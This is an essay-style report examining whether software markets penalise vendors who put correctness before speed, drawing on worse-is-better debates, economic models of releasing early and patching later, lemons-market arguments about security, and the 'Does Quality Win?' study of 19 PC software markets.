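# Do Software Markets Punish Vendors Who Put Correctness Before Speed?

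## What would it mean for a market to punish correctness?

Many people in the software industry believe that buyers reward whoever ships first, and that a vendor who spends more time and money removing defects before release loses customers to a faster rival. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) paraphrases the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that reliable software does not pay, because it is cheaper to ship the bugs and fix the 5 to 10 percent that draw complaints. If such a penalty exists, AI developers who accept delay or cost for the sake of safety may face it too.

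The belief is hard to check as stated because "slow" can mean two different things, and because a firm can fail for many reasons while its engineers blame their own high standards.

### Correctness and the two kinds of speed

Correctness means that software does what its specification or documentation promises, including under faults and attack. For example, a correct file system returns the same bytes that a user saved, even after a power cut if the manual promises this. Lampson, a veteran designer of computer systems, defines correctness mathematically. A program is correct if every sequence of steps that a user could see it perform is in the set of sequences that the specification allows.

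This definition is narrower than "good". Specifications often leave out running time, so a very slow program can be correct. A program can also be correct but lack a feature that every buyer wants, if nobody promised it. Lampson points out that code that does nothing satisfies any specification that only lists what must not happen.

Speed can mean release speed, which is how soon a usable product reaches buyers, or running speed, which is how fast the product performs once they have it. Lampson's table of design goals separates the two as "Is it ready?" and "Is it fast?", and lists dependability as "Does it work?" A vendor can give up either kind of speed to make its product more dependable. Six more months of testing delays the release. A database that waits until data is safely on disk before it reports success will be slower in a timing test than a rival that reports success at once.

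Accounts of commercial failure tend not to separate shipping late from running slowly. *RethinkDB: why we failed*, a post-mortem by the founder of a database company that closed, is an exception. It lists "timely arrival" and "palpable speed" separately among the things users had wanted. The difference matters because the penalty for shipping late has grown, while the penalty for running slowly has shrunk. Lampson thinks that getting to market early counts for much more now than in the 1980s, since a vendor and its competitors can each deploy a system as soon as their software is ready. Running speed has become less pressing for many tasks because machines are so much faster. A careful product that lost in 1985 because its checks made it too slow on the hardware of the day is therefore weak evidence about a careful product that arrives late today.

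Buyers also differ in how much correctness they want. Lampson divides software into precise and approximate kinds. Spreadsheets, word processors and programs that handle money are precise, because customers have a specification in mind, even an unwritten one, and get angry when the program breaks it. Web search and social media are approximate, and only need to be "good enough". He describes a large retailer that let hundreds of small teams change their own parts of its website without testing the changes together. Shoppers sometimes saw incomplete pages, which mattered little so long as the page with the order button was right. A vendor who mistakes approximate software for precise will spend too long on extra work that customers do not value. So the market could easily punish correctness in a search engine but not in a payroll system.

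### What ties buyers to a product

Three more terms help to explain why the order in which products arrive might matter as much as their quality. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging program does when a user's colleagues join. A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or give up to change vendor, such as the months a hospital would need to convert its old records and retrain its staff. A patch is a correction that the vendor sends to customers after release, such as a download that stops an accounting program from rounding a total wrongly. According to NIST's *patch management* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, patches correct both security and functional problems.

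*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that when products are incompatible, network effects and switching costs can lock customers, and even whole markets, into early choices. Customers may then stay with their current supplier even when a more efficient one appears. Lampson illustrates the size of this obstacle with an example from hardware. Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processor could not run programs made for Intel's chips, and he judged that it needed at least twice their performance to have any chance. The Alpha was well designed and well executed, but Intel's Pentium Pro turned out much faster than anyone had thought possible, and the Alpha failed.

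Lock-in of this kind penalises a vendor for being late, whether the delay came from careful testing or bad management. It would also protect a careful vendor who arrived first.

A vendor who ships early can correct some faults later with patches, but this has limits because other people's software comes to depend on how the product actually behaves, faults included. Lampson describes a Windows 3 application, with perhaps 10 million users, that contained a bad memory reference which did no visible harm. Windows 95 had stricter memory protection, and the same mistake crashed the program. This was before online updates, so Windows 95 included a special check for that one application and that one faulty call.

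### The case that worse is better

The best-known argument that the less careful product wins comes from Richard Gabriel, whose company, Lucid, sold the programming language Lisp. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, written around 1990, he tried to explain why the operating system Unix and its language C had spread everywhere while Lisp, which he thought better, had not. He contrasted two schools of design. He called the first "the right thing", or the MIT approach, and used two dialects of Lisp as examples. He called the second "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach, after the state where Bell Labs programmers wrote Unix. Both schools value the same four qualities but disagree about which to sacrifice when those qualities conflict.

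| Quality | The right thing (MIT) | Worse is better (New Jersey) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Matters more in the interface than in the code behind it | Comes before everything else, and matters more in the code than in the interface |
| Correctness | Admits no exceptions in anything a user can observe | Ranks slightly below simplicity |
| Consistency | Ranks level with correctness, and justifies some loss of simplicity and completeness | Gives way to simplicity in some cases |
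| Completeness | Extends to every case one can reasonably expect | Gives way to any other quality, and must give way to simple code |

He illustrated the difference with a conversation between a programmer from MIT and one who worked on Unix, about what should happen when an interruption arrives while the operating system is carrying out a lengthy request from a program. The MIT solution was to return the program to the point just before its request and let it make the request again afterwards, so that the person who wrote the program never had to think about it. Unix instead let the system routine finish, sometimes with an error code to signal that it had not done the job, and every programmer had to test for that code and try again. This kept the operating system simple but left more work for the people writing programs. By the definition of correctness above, Unix behaved correctly here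 as long as its manual mentioned the error code, and programs that failed to check for the code were incorrect.

Gabriel expected the simpler design to win in stages. Simple code is easy to move to a new machine and needs little memory, so it can run even on the half of all computers that are smaller or slower than the median. On those machines Unix and C supplied, in his estimate, 50 to 80 percent of what people wanted. They spread, and their users came to expect less. The large number of users then created pressure for improvement and supplied people to do the work, until the product provided nearly 90 percent of what people wanted. In 1987, he noted, Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but many more experts wanted to improve the C ones. The right thing, meanwhile, came out late because the last 20 percent of the function took 80 percent of the effort, and it ran well only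 on the most sophisticated hardware.

The slogan is better known than the argument behind it. In the table, the two schools are close together on correctness, and the New Jersey approach mainly sacrifices completeness. A firm that ships a small program that does a few things properly is following that approach fairly well. It also closely resembles a correctness-first vendor, since dropping features is a common way to reduce defects. The essay predicts trouble for the firm that wants to finish everything before it starts selling.

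The essay also mixes speed to market with speed of execution. Unix and C won partly because they were available early on many machines and partly because their programmers, as Gabriel says, learned to sacrifice some safety for performance and modest use of resources. The later improvement he describes is mostly in function. Lampson says that a vendor who ships early can add features later if the design allows it, but that adding dependability is harder. Gabriel's essay does not settle whether an early, faulty product eventually becomes correct or only becomes large.

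In the winter of 1991–92, Gabriel attacked his own essay as sour grapes from the Lisp camp in *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki. His strongest objection was that the two schools had never actually competed. Unix first became popular on the PDP-11, a cheap minicomputer, where the main alternative was a far worse system called RT-11. The operating systems that the MIT school admired ran on the PDP-10, a much more expensive machine for different customers. When those customers had to move to the Vax, which cost a fifth as much, they had no other choice of machine or operating system. On this account, hardware prices explain much of what the original essay credits to design philosophy. Bourbaki also doubted that the MIT solution to the interruption problem was more correct in practice, since it took about a hundred pages of assembly language in which any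 small slip could cause a serious error.

Gabriel then restated the argument under his own name in *Is Worse Really Better?*, this time in evolutionary terms. He argued that a system that occupies a large territory before its rivals appear has an advantage over them. In 2000 he wrote two position papers for the same conference panel. The first, *Back to the Future*, lamented that the good drives out the excellent. The second, written a month or so later under the same main title, defended worse-is-better. People now cite the doctrine in favour of haste, but he defended it partly on the ground that low-level languages force programmers to go slowly and attend to detail. He has since written that he still cannot decide whether worse is better.

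Of the objections, Bourbaki's matters most for the rest of this report. Unix clearly spread, but it is much less clear that buyers compared it with a more careful system available at a similar price and rejected the more careful one.

### A definition that evidence could contradict

A market is a large number of buyers making separate decisions, so "punishment" has to mean lost sales. In testable terms, buyers punish correctness when a vendor sells less than it would have with a version of the same product that was built faster or ran faster, because the extra care delayed the release, left out features, slowed the software or raised its price.

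No one can observe how a careful firm would have done had it rushed, so the best available test is to compare it with a less careful rival that sold to the same buyers at the same time, with similar prices and sales effort. A case that meets fewer of these conditions is weaker evidence. If the careful vendor gains customers from such a rival, or the careless one loses customers, that counts against the belief that markets punish correctness.

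"Lost" is too vague to describe what happened to a vendor. A vendor loses share when rivals grow faster, even if its own sales are rising. Lost share is the most direct sign that buyers prefer something else, though it does not show why they prefer it. Leaving the market is more final but often less informative, because firms close when they run out of cash, and a firm with a product that people like can run out of cash through weak selling or because its users expect to pay nothing. A purchase by another company may be a rich reward or a rescue, and we can tell which only from the price and what later happens to the product. Some vendors survive for decades in a niche, with a few customers who need what they make and pay well for it. That is a loss for a firm that aimed at the whole market, but not for one that chose the niche and earns a good return from it.

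These categories overlap even for a single small firm. In *RethinkDB is shutting down*, Akhmechet announced that his company was closing, that its engineers were joining the payments company Stripe, and that the team would try to keep the code alive as an open-source project. The *RethinkDB* page published by Y Combinator, his investor, gives the company's status as "Acquired". Gabriel's talk *Models of Software Acceptance* simply lists Multics, the ambitious operating system that preceded Unix, among technologies that "lost".

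Separating care from the other causes is hard because some of them result from care. A high price results from care if the maker spent two years on verification, but not if the product cost more because it ran only on an expensive computer. A missing feature counts if the vendor left it out to limit defects, but not if the vendor misjudged what customers wanted. The best evidence is the reasons buyers gave at the time of the sale, before anyone knew who would win. Founders' later explanations are also useful, but a founder has an obvious interest in saying the product was too good for its market.

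### Products that no buyer ever saw

Even a sound test can mislead if the cases that reach it are not typical. This error, called selection bias, has distorted studies of early market entry. In the same talk, Gabriel quotes a March 1996 report in *The Economist* on two academics, Tellis and Golder. Earlier researchers had found that the first firm in a market ended up with an average share of 30 percent, against 13 percent for latecomers. But they had surveyed only surviving companies and brands, which left out every pioneer that had failed. Some survivors were also mistaken for pioneers. For example, Procter & Gamble claimed to have created the American market for disposable nappies, but a brand called Chux had entered it a quarter of a century earlier. Tellis and Golder used reports written while each of 50 markets was still developing. They found that almost half of the true pioneers had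 failed and that the survivors' average share was 10 percent.

A count of products on the market misses careful software projects that never reached a buyer. In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration began a new air traffic control system, the Advanced Automation System, and it gave up a decade later after spending several billion dollars. Lampson attributes the failure mainly to a demand for 99.99999 percent reliability, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year, and to the agency's habit of treating its contractor as an enemy.

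Sometimes a vendor drops only the careful part of a product and ships the rest. Microsoft planned to write much of Windows Vista as managed code in its language C#, which would have made the system much more secure. The designers of C# had put the needs of ordinary application programmers first, and by the time managers accepted that the language did not suit an operating system, it was too late to fix it. According to Lampson, programmers had to rewrite that code in C++. Vista's sales are not evidence of how customers judged the more secure version, because Microsoft never offered it to them.

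Omissions like these make care look like less of a disadvantage than it is, since they leave only the careful projects that were finished. The bias can also run the other way. Engineers write essays about admirable products that failed but mostly forget the shoddy ones, so a collection of famous failures will contain too many careful products. Tellis and Golder's remedy, reading what people wrote before the outcome was known, helps find forgotten products of both kinds, but not projects that companies cancelled in private.

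## Why can it pay to ship early and fix later?

A vendor with a nearly finished program can start selling it or keep testing it. If the vendor sells now, customers will run into defects that it will have to repair. If it waits, it gives up the income it could have earned meanwhile. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled this choice and found that the better option depends on how many customers the vendor has.

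### How the size of the market changes the decision

Most of the cost of a patch comes from making it. Engineers have to find the cause of a fault, correct it and check that the correction breaks nothing else. They do this once, and sending the patch to a million customers costs little more than sending it to a thousand. But the income a vendor loses by waiting grows with the number of customers. So a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch later.

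Suppose a vendor earns $10 a month from each customer. It can remove the program's defects by testing for six more months, or it can release the program now and spend $3 million on patches. Until the patches arrive, the defects do some harm to each customer, and the vendor must compensate the customer for that harm.

| Customers | Harm per customer | Cost of waiting six months | Cost of shipping now and patching | Cheaper choice |
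|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20 | $0.6 million | $3.2 million | Wait |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $60 million | $23 million | Ship now |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $60 million | $103 million | Wait |

If each customer suffers $20 of harm, the small vendor does better to wait and the large one does better to ship, although the program and its defects are the same. Waiting and shipping cost the same at 75,000 customers. In general, with N customers who each suffer h dollars of harm, shipping now is cheaper when 60N is greater than 3,000,000 + hN.

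So once the harm reaches $60 per customer, which is what the vendor would earn from that customer in six months, no market is large enough to justify shipping early. But this assumes that the vendor pays for all the harm. If it has to cover only $20 of each $100 of harm, shipping now costs it $23 million again, so it ships and its customers bear the other $80 million. How much a vendor can avoid paying depends partly on liability law.

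Arora and colleagues contrast software with physical goods, where the size of the market has no effect on quality. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model must pay a mechanic to repair every car. If the repair costs $50 per car and the harm $20, releasing early costs $70 per car. If waiting costs $60 per car, the carmaker should wait whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. With comparable costs, the software monopolist in their model releases a buggier product than the maker of a physical good, but also invests more in support afterwards.

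A 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* showed that better patching gives a vendor more reason to release early, and vice versa. The large vendor whose customers each suffer $100 of harm might spend another $2 million to deliver patches within hours. If this cuts the harm to $40 per customer, shipping early costs $45 million and becomes cheaper than waiting.

### Why customers may prefer the buggier product

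A program with bugs can be more useful than no program. Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Some people who could use the software won't pay the monopolist's price, and having fewer customers gives it less reason to ship early.

Suppose that in the example, 100,000 people would use the program if it were free, and would get an average benefit of $10 a month from it. The vendor earns most by selling it to 60,000 of them at $10 a month. Waiting costs the vendor $3.6 million and shipping now costs it $4.2 million, so it waits. If all 100,000 people could have the program, waiting would cost them $6 million in lost benefit, while shipping now would cost them $5 million.

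In the 2003 version, Arora and colleagues added a competing firm and found that the firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers still get more from it because they can use it sooner and the firm spends more on patching. Judging vendors by their bug counts on release day would therefore favor the worse one.

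This complicates the complaint that markets punish correctness. If a careful firm loses sales to a rival of this kind, the market has punished it in the sense defined earlier, but the buyers have chosen well. The complaint is stronger when buyers end up with software that serves them worse, but explaining that outcome requires other mechanisms, such as lock-in or buyers' ignorance.

### Letting customers and outsiders find the bugs

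Early release also lets customers do part of the testing. In the usual model, the number of bugs a vendor's own testers find each month is proportional to the number that remain, so they find fewer each month. If they find a fifth of the remaining bugs each month, six months of testing removes about 74 percent of them. Another six months brings the total to only 93 percent.

In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) built a model in which users take over this search after release. The search speeds up as more users agree to send error reports, so a popular program can get far more testing than its maker could pay for. Users also run the program alongside other software, in combinations that testers often cannot reproduce. August and Niculescu note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million crash reports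 a day around 2010. They also quote a 2002 memo in which Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, told customers that error reporting had helped eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update.

In August and Niculescu's model, as in the worked example, the six months of waiting are lost for good, because the product goes out of date on a fixed day no matter when sales begin. But the model also includes effects that the worked example leaves out. Bugs slow adoption and reduce customers' goodwill, and the vendor has to process every report. Because of these effects, a firm sometimes does better to delay release when customers become better at reporting bugs. August and Niculescu found this for firms with poor development methods, when processing reports was expensive compared with the loss of goodwill.

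A vendor can release software earlier without testing it less overall if testing continues after release. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, studied this policy for custom-built software for large organisations. The best release date was earlier and the total expected cost lower than when testing stopped on release day, yet the software was more reliable throughout its life.

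Security flaws are harder to leave for later, because some of the people looking for them are attackers. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, modelled a vendor in this position. Let R(t) be the commercial value of launching at time t, and K(t) the chance that a severe flaw is still in the product at that time. Both fall as the vendor waits, but each extra week of testing removes less risk than the week before. If we set aside minor flaws and the embarrassment of public disclosure, the vendor chooses t to maximise

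R(t) − K(t) × P × C

where P is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before a friendly researcher does, and C is what the resulting breach costs the vendor. The vendor should stop testing when another week would lose as much launch value as it saves in expected breach costs. It therefore waits longer if breaches cost it more, or if the software is inherently riskier.

Many vendors now offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws privately. A bounty makes it more likely that a friendly researcher finds a flaw before an attacker does, and in the basic version of the model this leads the vendor to release earlier. The effect weakens, and can vanish, if the vendor is slow to turn reports into working patches. Gal-Or and colleagues say AI could strengthen or weaken the effect, since it helps engineers draft patches but also helps people submit many poor reports that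 someone must check. They add that if AI makes an early launch less valuable, the vendor has less reason to hurry.

### Racing for customers who will find it hard to leave

So far, waiting has cost the vendor six months of income. It can cost far more if a rival uses those months to sign up customers who will then find it hard to switch. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that such incentives explained insecure software at least as well as technical difficulty did.

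Anderson pointed to network effects, switching costs and the cost of producing software, where the first copy may cost millions and later copies almost nothing. If firms with such costs compete only on price, they drive the price towards zero. Markets with all these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor has to get in quickly. People associated Microsoft in particular with the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this attitude perfectly rational in many markets of this kind, though some cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

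He also cited a result from network economics that a vendor's customers are worth, in total, what it would cost them all to switch to a competitor. We can use this to estimate roughly what a vendor loses if a rival ships first. The small vendor in the table did better to wait, but if each of its 10,000 customers would have to spend $400 to switch, together they are worth about $4 million. If waiting means losing all of them to a rival, it costs $4 million instead of $0.6 million. Shipping immediately costs $3.2 million, so the small vendor now does better to ship with the bugs.

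The same race affects what the vendor builds. People buy an operating system largely for the applications that run on it, so its maker has to please the firms that write them. Anderson argued that strict security would make those developers' work harder and so reduce the system's value. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had controls on what each program could access, but developers could easily bypass them, and most applications ran with full administrator powers. Longer testing would not have fixed this, because the weak controls were convenient for the developers Microsoft most needed to attract.

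Lock-in also makes it less certain that a vendor will "get it right by version 3." The vendor in Arora and colleagues' model patches its product because customers value the support. A vendor whose customers cannot easily leave has less reason to do so. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore described a common pattern in which a platform maker ignores security while building its position, then later adds too much of it, in a form that benefits the vendor by tying customers in more tightly.

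Anderson supported his argument with examples, mostly about Microsoft, and acknowledged that economists disagreed about network effects. His account explains why a firm might rationally rush, but the data from many markets, which come next, are a better guide to whether the firms that rushed won.

### When buyers cannot tell good software from bad

Even without a race, a careful vendor can lose if buyers cannot see the difference its care makes. Anderson explained this with a version of the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In the example, a town has 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers do not. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come onto the market. Buyers soon notice, and the price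 falls to $1,000.

This is a case of information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about quality than the buyer can find out. Anderson and Moore applied it to software in a later paper, which the security blogger Richard Bejtlich quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*. If users cannot tell a good antivirus program from a bad one, they may as well buy the bad one for $10 instead of the good one for $20. The maker of the better program then cannot recover what it spent on quality. Anderson and Moore pointed out that software is worse than used cars in one respect, because often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is.

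The argument fits security flaws much better than crashes. An accountant will soon notice if a program crashes every afternoon, and can refuse to renew the contract or warn colleagues at other firms, but a flaw that lets an attacker read the accounts may go unnoticed for years. So the lemons problem should hurt vendors who invest in security more than vendors who invest in reliability, and it should hurt less where customers buy repeatedly and tell each other about their experiences.

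Some buyers would not pay for security even if they could measure it, because the harm from poor security falls on other people. Economists call this an externality. In an example Anderson took from the economist Hal Varian, computer owners might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own machines but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

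Having an expert inspect a product doesn't always remedy buyers' ignorance. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. Under a later European scheme, and then under the international Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory instead. Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Certificates for websites had a similar problem. Anderson and Moore cite research by Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large company.

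### When the vendor runs the software itself

Many vendors now run their programs on their own computers and sell access over the internet, which is called software as a service. When such a program fails, the vendor directly bears more of the cost than if customers ran it themselves. In the worked example, making the vendor pay for more of the harm gave it a reason to wait, so we might expect these vendors to be more careful.

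In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) modeled a monopolist software vendor. They found that a vendor who runs the software for its customers does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run it themselves, and by patching a smaller proportion of those defects. It also makes a larger profit, despite higher defect costs.

Price may be part of the reason. A customer who expects to lose $20 to a program's defects will pay about $20 less for it, so the vendor bears that cost even if it never pays compensation. If the vendor instead runs the software and absorbs the $20 loss itself, it can charge $20 more, so its incentive to remove defects is much the same. Running the software might then favour speed if it makes faults cheaper to deal with, since one repair on the vendor's machines reaches every customer at once. This reasoning works only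 if customers foresee the harm. If they do not, a traditional vendor can ignore the harm, but a vendor that runs the software cannot and may well be more careful as a result.

Choudhary and Zhang found that, in their model, the vendor running the software may leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient. It may therefore spend more on removing some faults than their removal is worth to society.

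An earlier model is compatible with theirs despite an apparent conflict. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, found that under most conditions vendors invest more in development, and reach higher quality, when they sell software as a service than when they sell permanent licences. But that model depends on how new features reach customers, so its "quality" has more to do with what a program offers than with whether it works as promised. A subscription vendor could easily add more features than a rival selling permanent licences and ship them with more bugs.

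### The conditions that favour care

In these models, fixing bugs before release is most likely to pay in a small market, because a patch costs as much to write for a few customers as for a million. For a firm that sells scheduling software to 200 hospitals, a $3 million repair bill comes to $15,000 per hospital.

Care is also profitable when a patch cannot undo the damage. If a backup program destroys a customer's files, fixing the program will not restore them. If a technician has to visit every device to install the fix, the software vendor is in much the same position as the carmaker, and a large market is no longer a reason to hurry. In both cases, though, the harm has to cost the vendor money, through compensation, lost renewals or buyers who foresee the danger and refuse to pay full price. Even severe harm to people who have no dealings with the vendor will not slow it down unless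 something else makes it pay.

A vendor loses little by waiting when customers are in no hurry. If companies will change their payroll system only at the start of a tax year, for example, a vendor that finishes testing in October loses nothing to one that finished in June, provided that customers have not already signed contracts. A rival's early lead also matters less if its customers can easily switch when something better arrives. Buyers will pay extra for care only if they can recognise it, perhaps from a long trial or independent tests.

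Some kinds of care add little time at the end of a project. August and Niculescu reproduce figures for firms graded on how well they define and control their development process. Firms in the lowest grade averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, and firms in the highest averaged 1.05. A firm that makes fewer mistakes during development has fewer to remove before release, so it can release early with fairly correct software. In the models of release timing, this is not an argument for waiting, but it may be their most useful result for a vendor that puts correctness first.

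For security, a product's design may matter more than the length of testing. Anderson imagined a large system with a million bugs, each appearing about once in a billion hours. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours will find roughly one. A defender with 10 million hours will find thousands, but will probably miss the one the attacker found. Extra months of testing barely change those odds. Anderson wrote that one solution was to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find its bugs. He did not expect the big platform vendors to do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

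## Across many software markets, does the better product win?

*Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) examined 19 markets for personal-computer products and found that the better product usually overtook its rival within a few years. This is good evidence against the idea that early products keep their markets, but much weaker evidence about how careful vendors fare, because the paper's measure of quality covered much more than correctness.

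### What happened in 19 markets

The data ran from the early 1980s to the late 1990s. Most of the markets were for software, such as word processors, databases and web browsers, but some were for internet access and microprocessors. Tellis and colleagues measured quality using reviews in *PC Magazine*, *PC/Computing*, *PC World* and, for Apple's computers, *Macworld*. Two trained raters read the reviews and scored each product from 2 to 10 for each year. The researchers measured the size of a product's network by its market share over the previous three years, because people replaced or upgraded this kind of software about every three years.

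They then compared pairs of rival products and found 34 cases in which the smaller one overtook the larger in market share. In 6 of these, the product had also overtaken its rival in quality that year, in 17 it had done so a few years earlier, and in 7 it had already been the better product. The other 4 had no connection with quality. So 30 of the 34 changes, or 88 percent, favoured the better product. On average, a product took the lead 2.2 years after it became the better one.

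In another 18 cases, a product overtook its rival in quality, but the order of their market shares stayed the same. Eight of these products already had the larger share, and in four cases the data may have covered too few years to show a change. The other six products were small or quickly lost their advantage.

The study's best-known figure, that market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average, exaggerates how quickly they fell. In nearly every market, a market's average is the number of years of data divided by the number of leaders. For spreadsheets it is seven years, because two products led in 14 years. Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Windows were all still leading when the data ended, so the average leaves out the many years they led afterward.

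### How Excel overtook Lotus

Lotus led the PC spreadsheet market in share and quality from 1983. Microsoft launched Excel for the PC in 1987, and reviewers at first rated it below Lotus. Excel became the better product in 1989 and the market leader in 1993. Tellis and colleagues describe similar changes in two other markets.

| Market | Old leader | New leader | Year it led in quality | Year it led in share |
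|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Lotus | Excel | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word processors | WordStar | WordPerfect | 1985 | 1989 |
| Word processors | WordPerfect | Microsoft Word | 1991 | 1993 |
| Personal finance | Managing Your Money | Quicken | 1988 | 1990 |

Lotus's early lead delayed Excel but did not stop it. Switching may have been easier than it looked, since each program could increasingly read the other's files. The longest delay in the study was in network operating systems, which run the machines that store an office's shared files. Microsoft's Windows NT took five years to overtake Novell's NetWare after reviewers began to rate it higher. Tellis and colleagues attributed the delay to network effects, which they thought were stronger for products that people use to share their work.

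This evidence does not show that Excel or Windows NT won by being more correct, because the researchers did not record how often either program failed. Microsoft also sold Excel for two years while it was rated below Lotus, improving it during that time, which is close to the strategy of shipping early and fixing later.

### How a better product can beat a larger network

A product with many users should be hard to displace if people buy whatever their colleagues use. Tellis and colleagues argued that buying what colleagues use can also help a better newcomer, as long as some buyers choose on quality.

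Suppose a better product arrives with no users, and everyone in the market buys again every three years. One buyer in five studies the products and picks the better one. Each of the others asks three randomly chosen colleagues and buys what most of them use. The better product has 20 percent of the market after the first round of buying, 28 percent after the second, and more than half after the fifth. Eventually everyone uses it, including the people who never looked at its quality.

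Now suppose that only one buyer in twenty studies the products. The better product gets stuck at about 6 percent, because people who ask three colleagues nearly always find that most of them use the old one. If q is the proportion of buyers who study the products, and p is the better product's share now, its share after the next round will be

q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³)

where 3p² − 2p³ is the chance that at least two of the three colleagues use it. In this example, the better product takes over the market only if more than one buyer in nine can recognise it.

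Far more buyers can recognise good features than good security, so a market could settle on the product with the best features and stay with it for years, even if a rival is more secure.

### What the reviewers meant by quality

In an appendix, Tellis and colleagues list the kinds of phrase that earned each score. A product got a 10 if reviewers called it the most powerful available or praised its "wealth of features and flexibility", and a 2 if they found it sluggish or lacking necessary features. The researchers named reliability as one part of quality, along with speed and ease of use, but none of the phrases mentions bugs, crashes or lost data. The closest is a description of a well-planned product with "a few problems", which earned a 6.

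One spreadsheet maker might add twenty new features and a few hundred bugs, while another leaves the features out so that it can test the rest properly. A reviewer who tries both programs for a week will enjoy the features and probably miss most of the bugs, and so might score the first program 10 and the second 6. If the first then took over the market, Tellis and colleagues would have recorded a win for quality, even though buyers had punished correctness in the sense defined earlier.

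A vendor that gives up features or running speed to reduce defects could easily score lower on this scale, while one that spends an extra year adding features and improving reliability would score higher. The study is therefore encouraging mainly for vendors whose care only delays release.

### The products and failures that nobody counted

The journal published five commentaries alongside the study. In one of them, *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) praised the evidence but pointed out that it covered only products that firms had chosen to launch. A firm might have held back a better product because it thought the leader's network was too strong. This selection bias would make quality look more powerful than it is.

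Ratchford also thought that some winners had advantages besides quality. Microsoft could get its software preinstalled on new computers, and it made Excel compatible with Lotus. His main counterexample was Windows. Together with its predecessor DOS, it had dominated personal computing for more than 25 years without being clearly better than Apple's Macintosh system or Linux. The study could not detect this because the researchers treated PCs and Macs as separate markets. The only change of leader they found among PC operating systems was from DOS to Windows, both made by Microsoft, and Windows could run DOS programs.

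In a rejoinder to the critics, Tellis and colleagues said that unlaunched products were probably not a widespread problem, since several brands had entered with lower quality than their rivals and improved later. But Ratchford was worried about good products that never appeared, and the entry of some poor ones is weak evidence against that. They agreed that bundling and compatibility could help a product win, but did not think this was the main reason why quality won. Their original article had offered some evidence on bundling. Microsoft Money, a personal finance program, had the company's name and distribution behind it, but reviewers consistently rated it below Quicken and it never caught up in the years they studied. The rejoinder attributed quality's success mainly to "market mavens", a small group of well-informed buyers who try new products early and tell other people about them. In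 the example above, they are the one in five who study the products.

Steven Shugan raised a different problem in *Ignore Successful Followers* (2009). Each successful product raises the standard for the next one, so a firm that takes longer needs a better product to get noticed. Excel had to beat a version of Lotus that had been improving for years. Some late firms never reach the standard and give up before launching, so nobody counts them as failures. Shugan's example was 3dfx, once the leading maker of video cards, which was several months late with its next generation and then went bankrupt with many products still in development. After that, the market lead alternated between its surviving rivals, ATI and NVIDIA, depending on which shipped each new generation first.

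Tellis and colleagues accepted that early entry had advantages, but still advised firms to put superior quality ahead of timing, writing that "it is better to be better than to be first". But a manager deciding whether to spend another six months on a product can't know whether it will turn out better than what rivals have released by then. To know whether waiting helps firms on average, we would need to count those that waited and never launched.

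### Whether size produced the quality

Other commentators doubted that the statistics showed quality had the stronger effect. Peter Rossi, in *Both Network Effects and Quality Are Important* (2009), looked at how yearly changes in quality and network size related to changes in market share. The coefficient for network size was almost twice the one for quality, so he thought a reader could conclude that network size mattered more. Tellis and colleagues replied that the two variables were on different scales. When they adjusted for this, the figures were 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size. Their reply answers Rossi's point, but the two variables together explained only about 17 percent of the variation in yearly changes in share. Advertising and distribution, which the researchers could not measure, could explain much of the rest.

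They also checked whether popular products got kinder reviews. A product's quality score in one year helped predict its market share in the next, but its share did not help predict its later score. Rossi objected that a score can predict market share without quality causing it. Still, the test makes it less likely that reviewers were just following sales.

The study is weaker evidence about slower effects. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan argued in *Moving Targets* (2009) that a successful firm can use its profits to improve a poor product over several years. They gave the example of Microsoft's web browser, which was weak at first but which the company had the money to improve. If this is common, some of the "better" products in the study may have been rushed ones whose makers could afford to fix them. A small, careful vendor with no other income could not do the same.

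Brown and Morgan also described laboratory experiments on price. Groups of four players repeatedly chose between two platforms, one better than the other, and each player gained when others made the same choice. When the better platform had a moderate price, most groups soon settled on it. When it was expensive, they settled on the worse one, which was then better value. A vendor that charges extra to cover verification could lose customers in the same way, even if they fully understood what it was offering. Tellis and colleagues had reasonably good price data for only nine of their 19 markets, so they could say little about this.

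### How much it helps to be early

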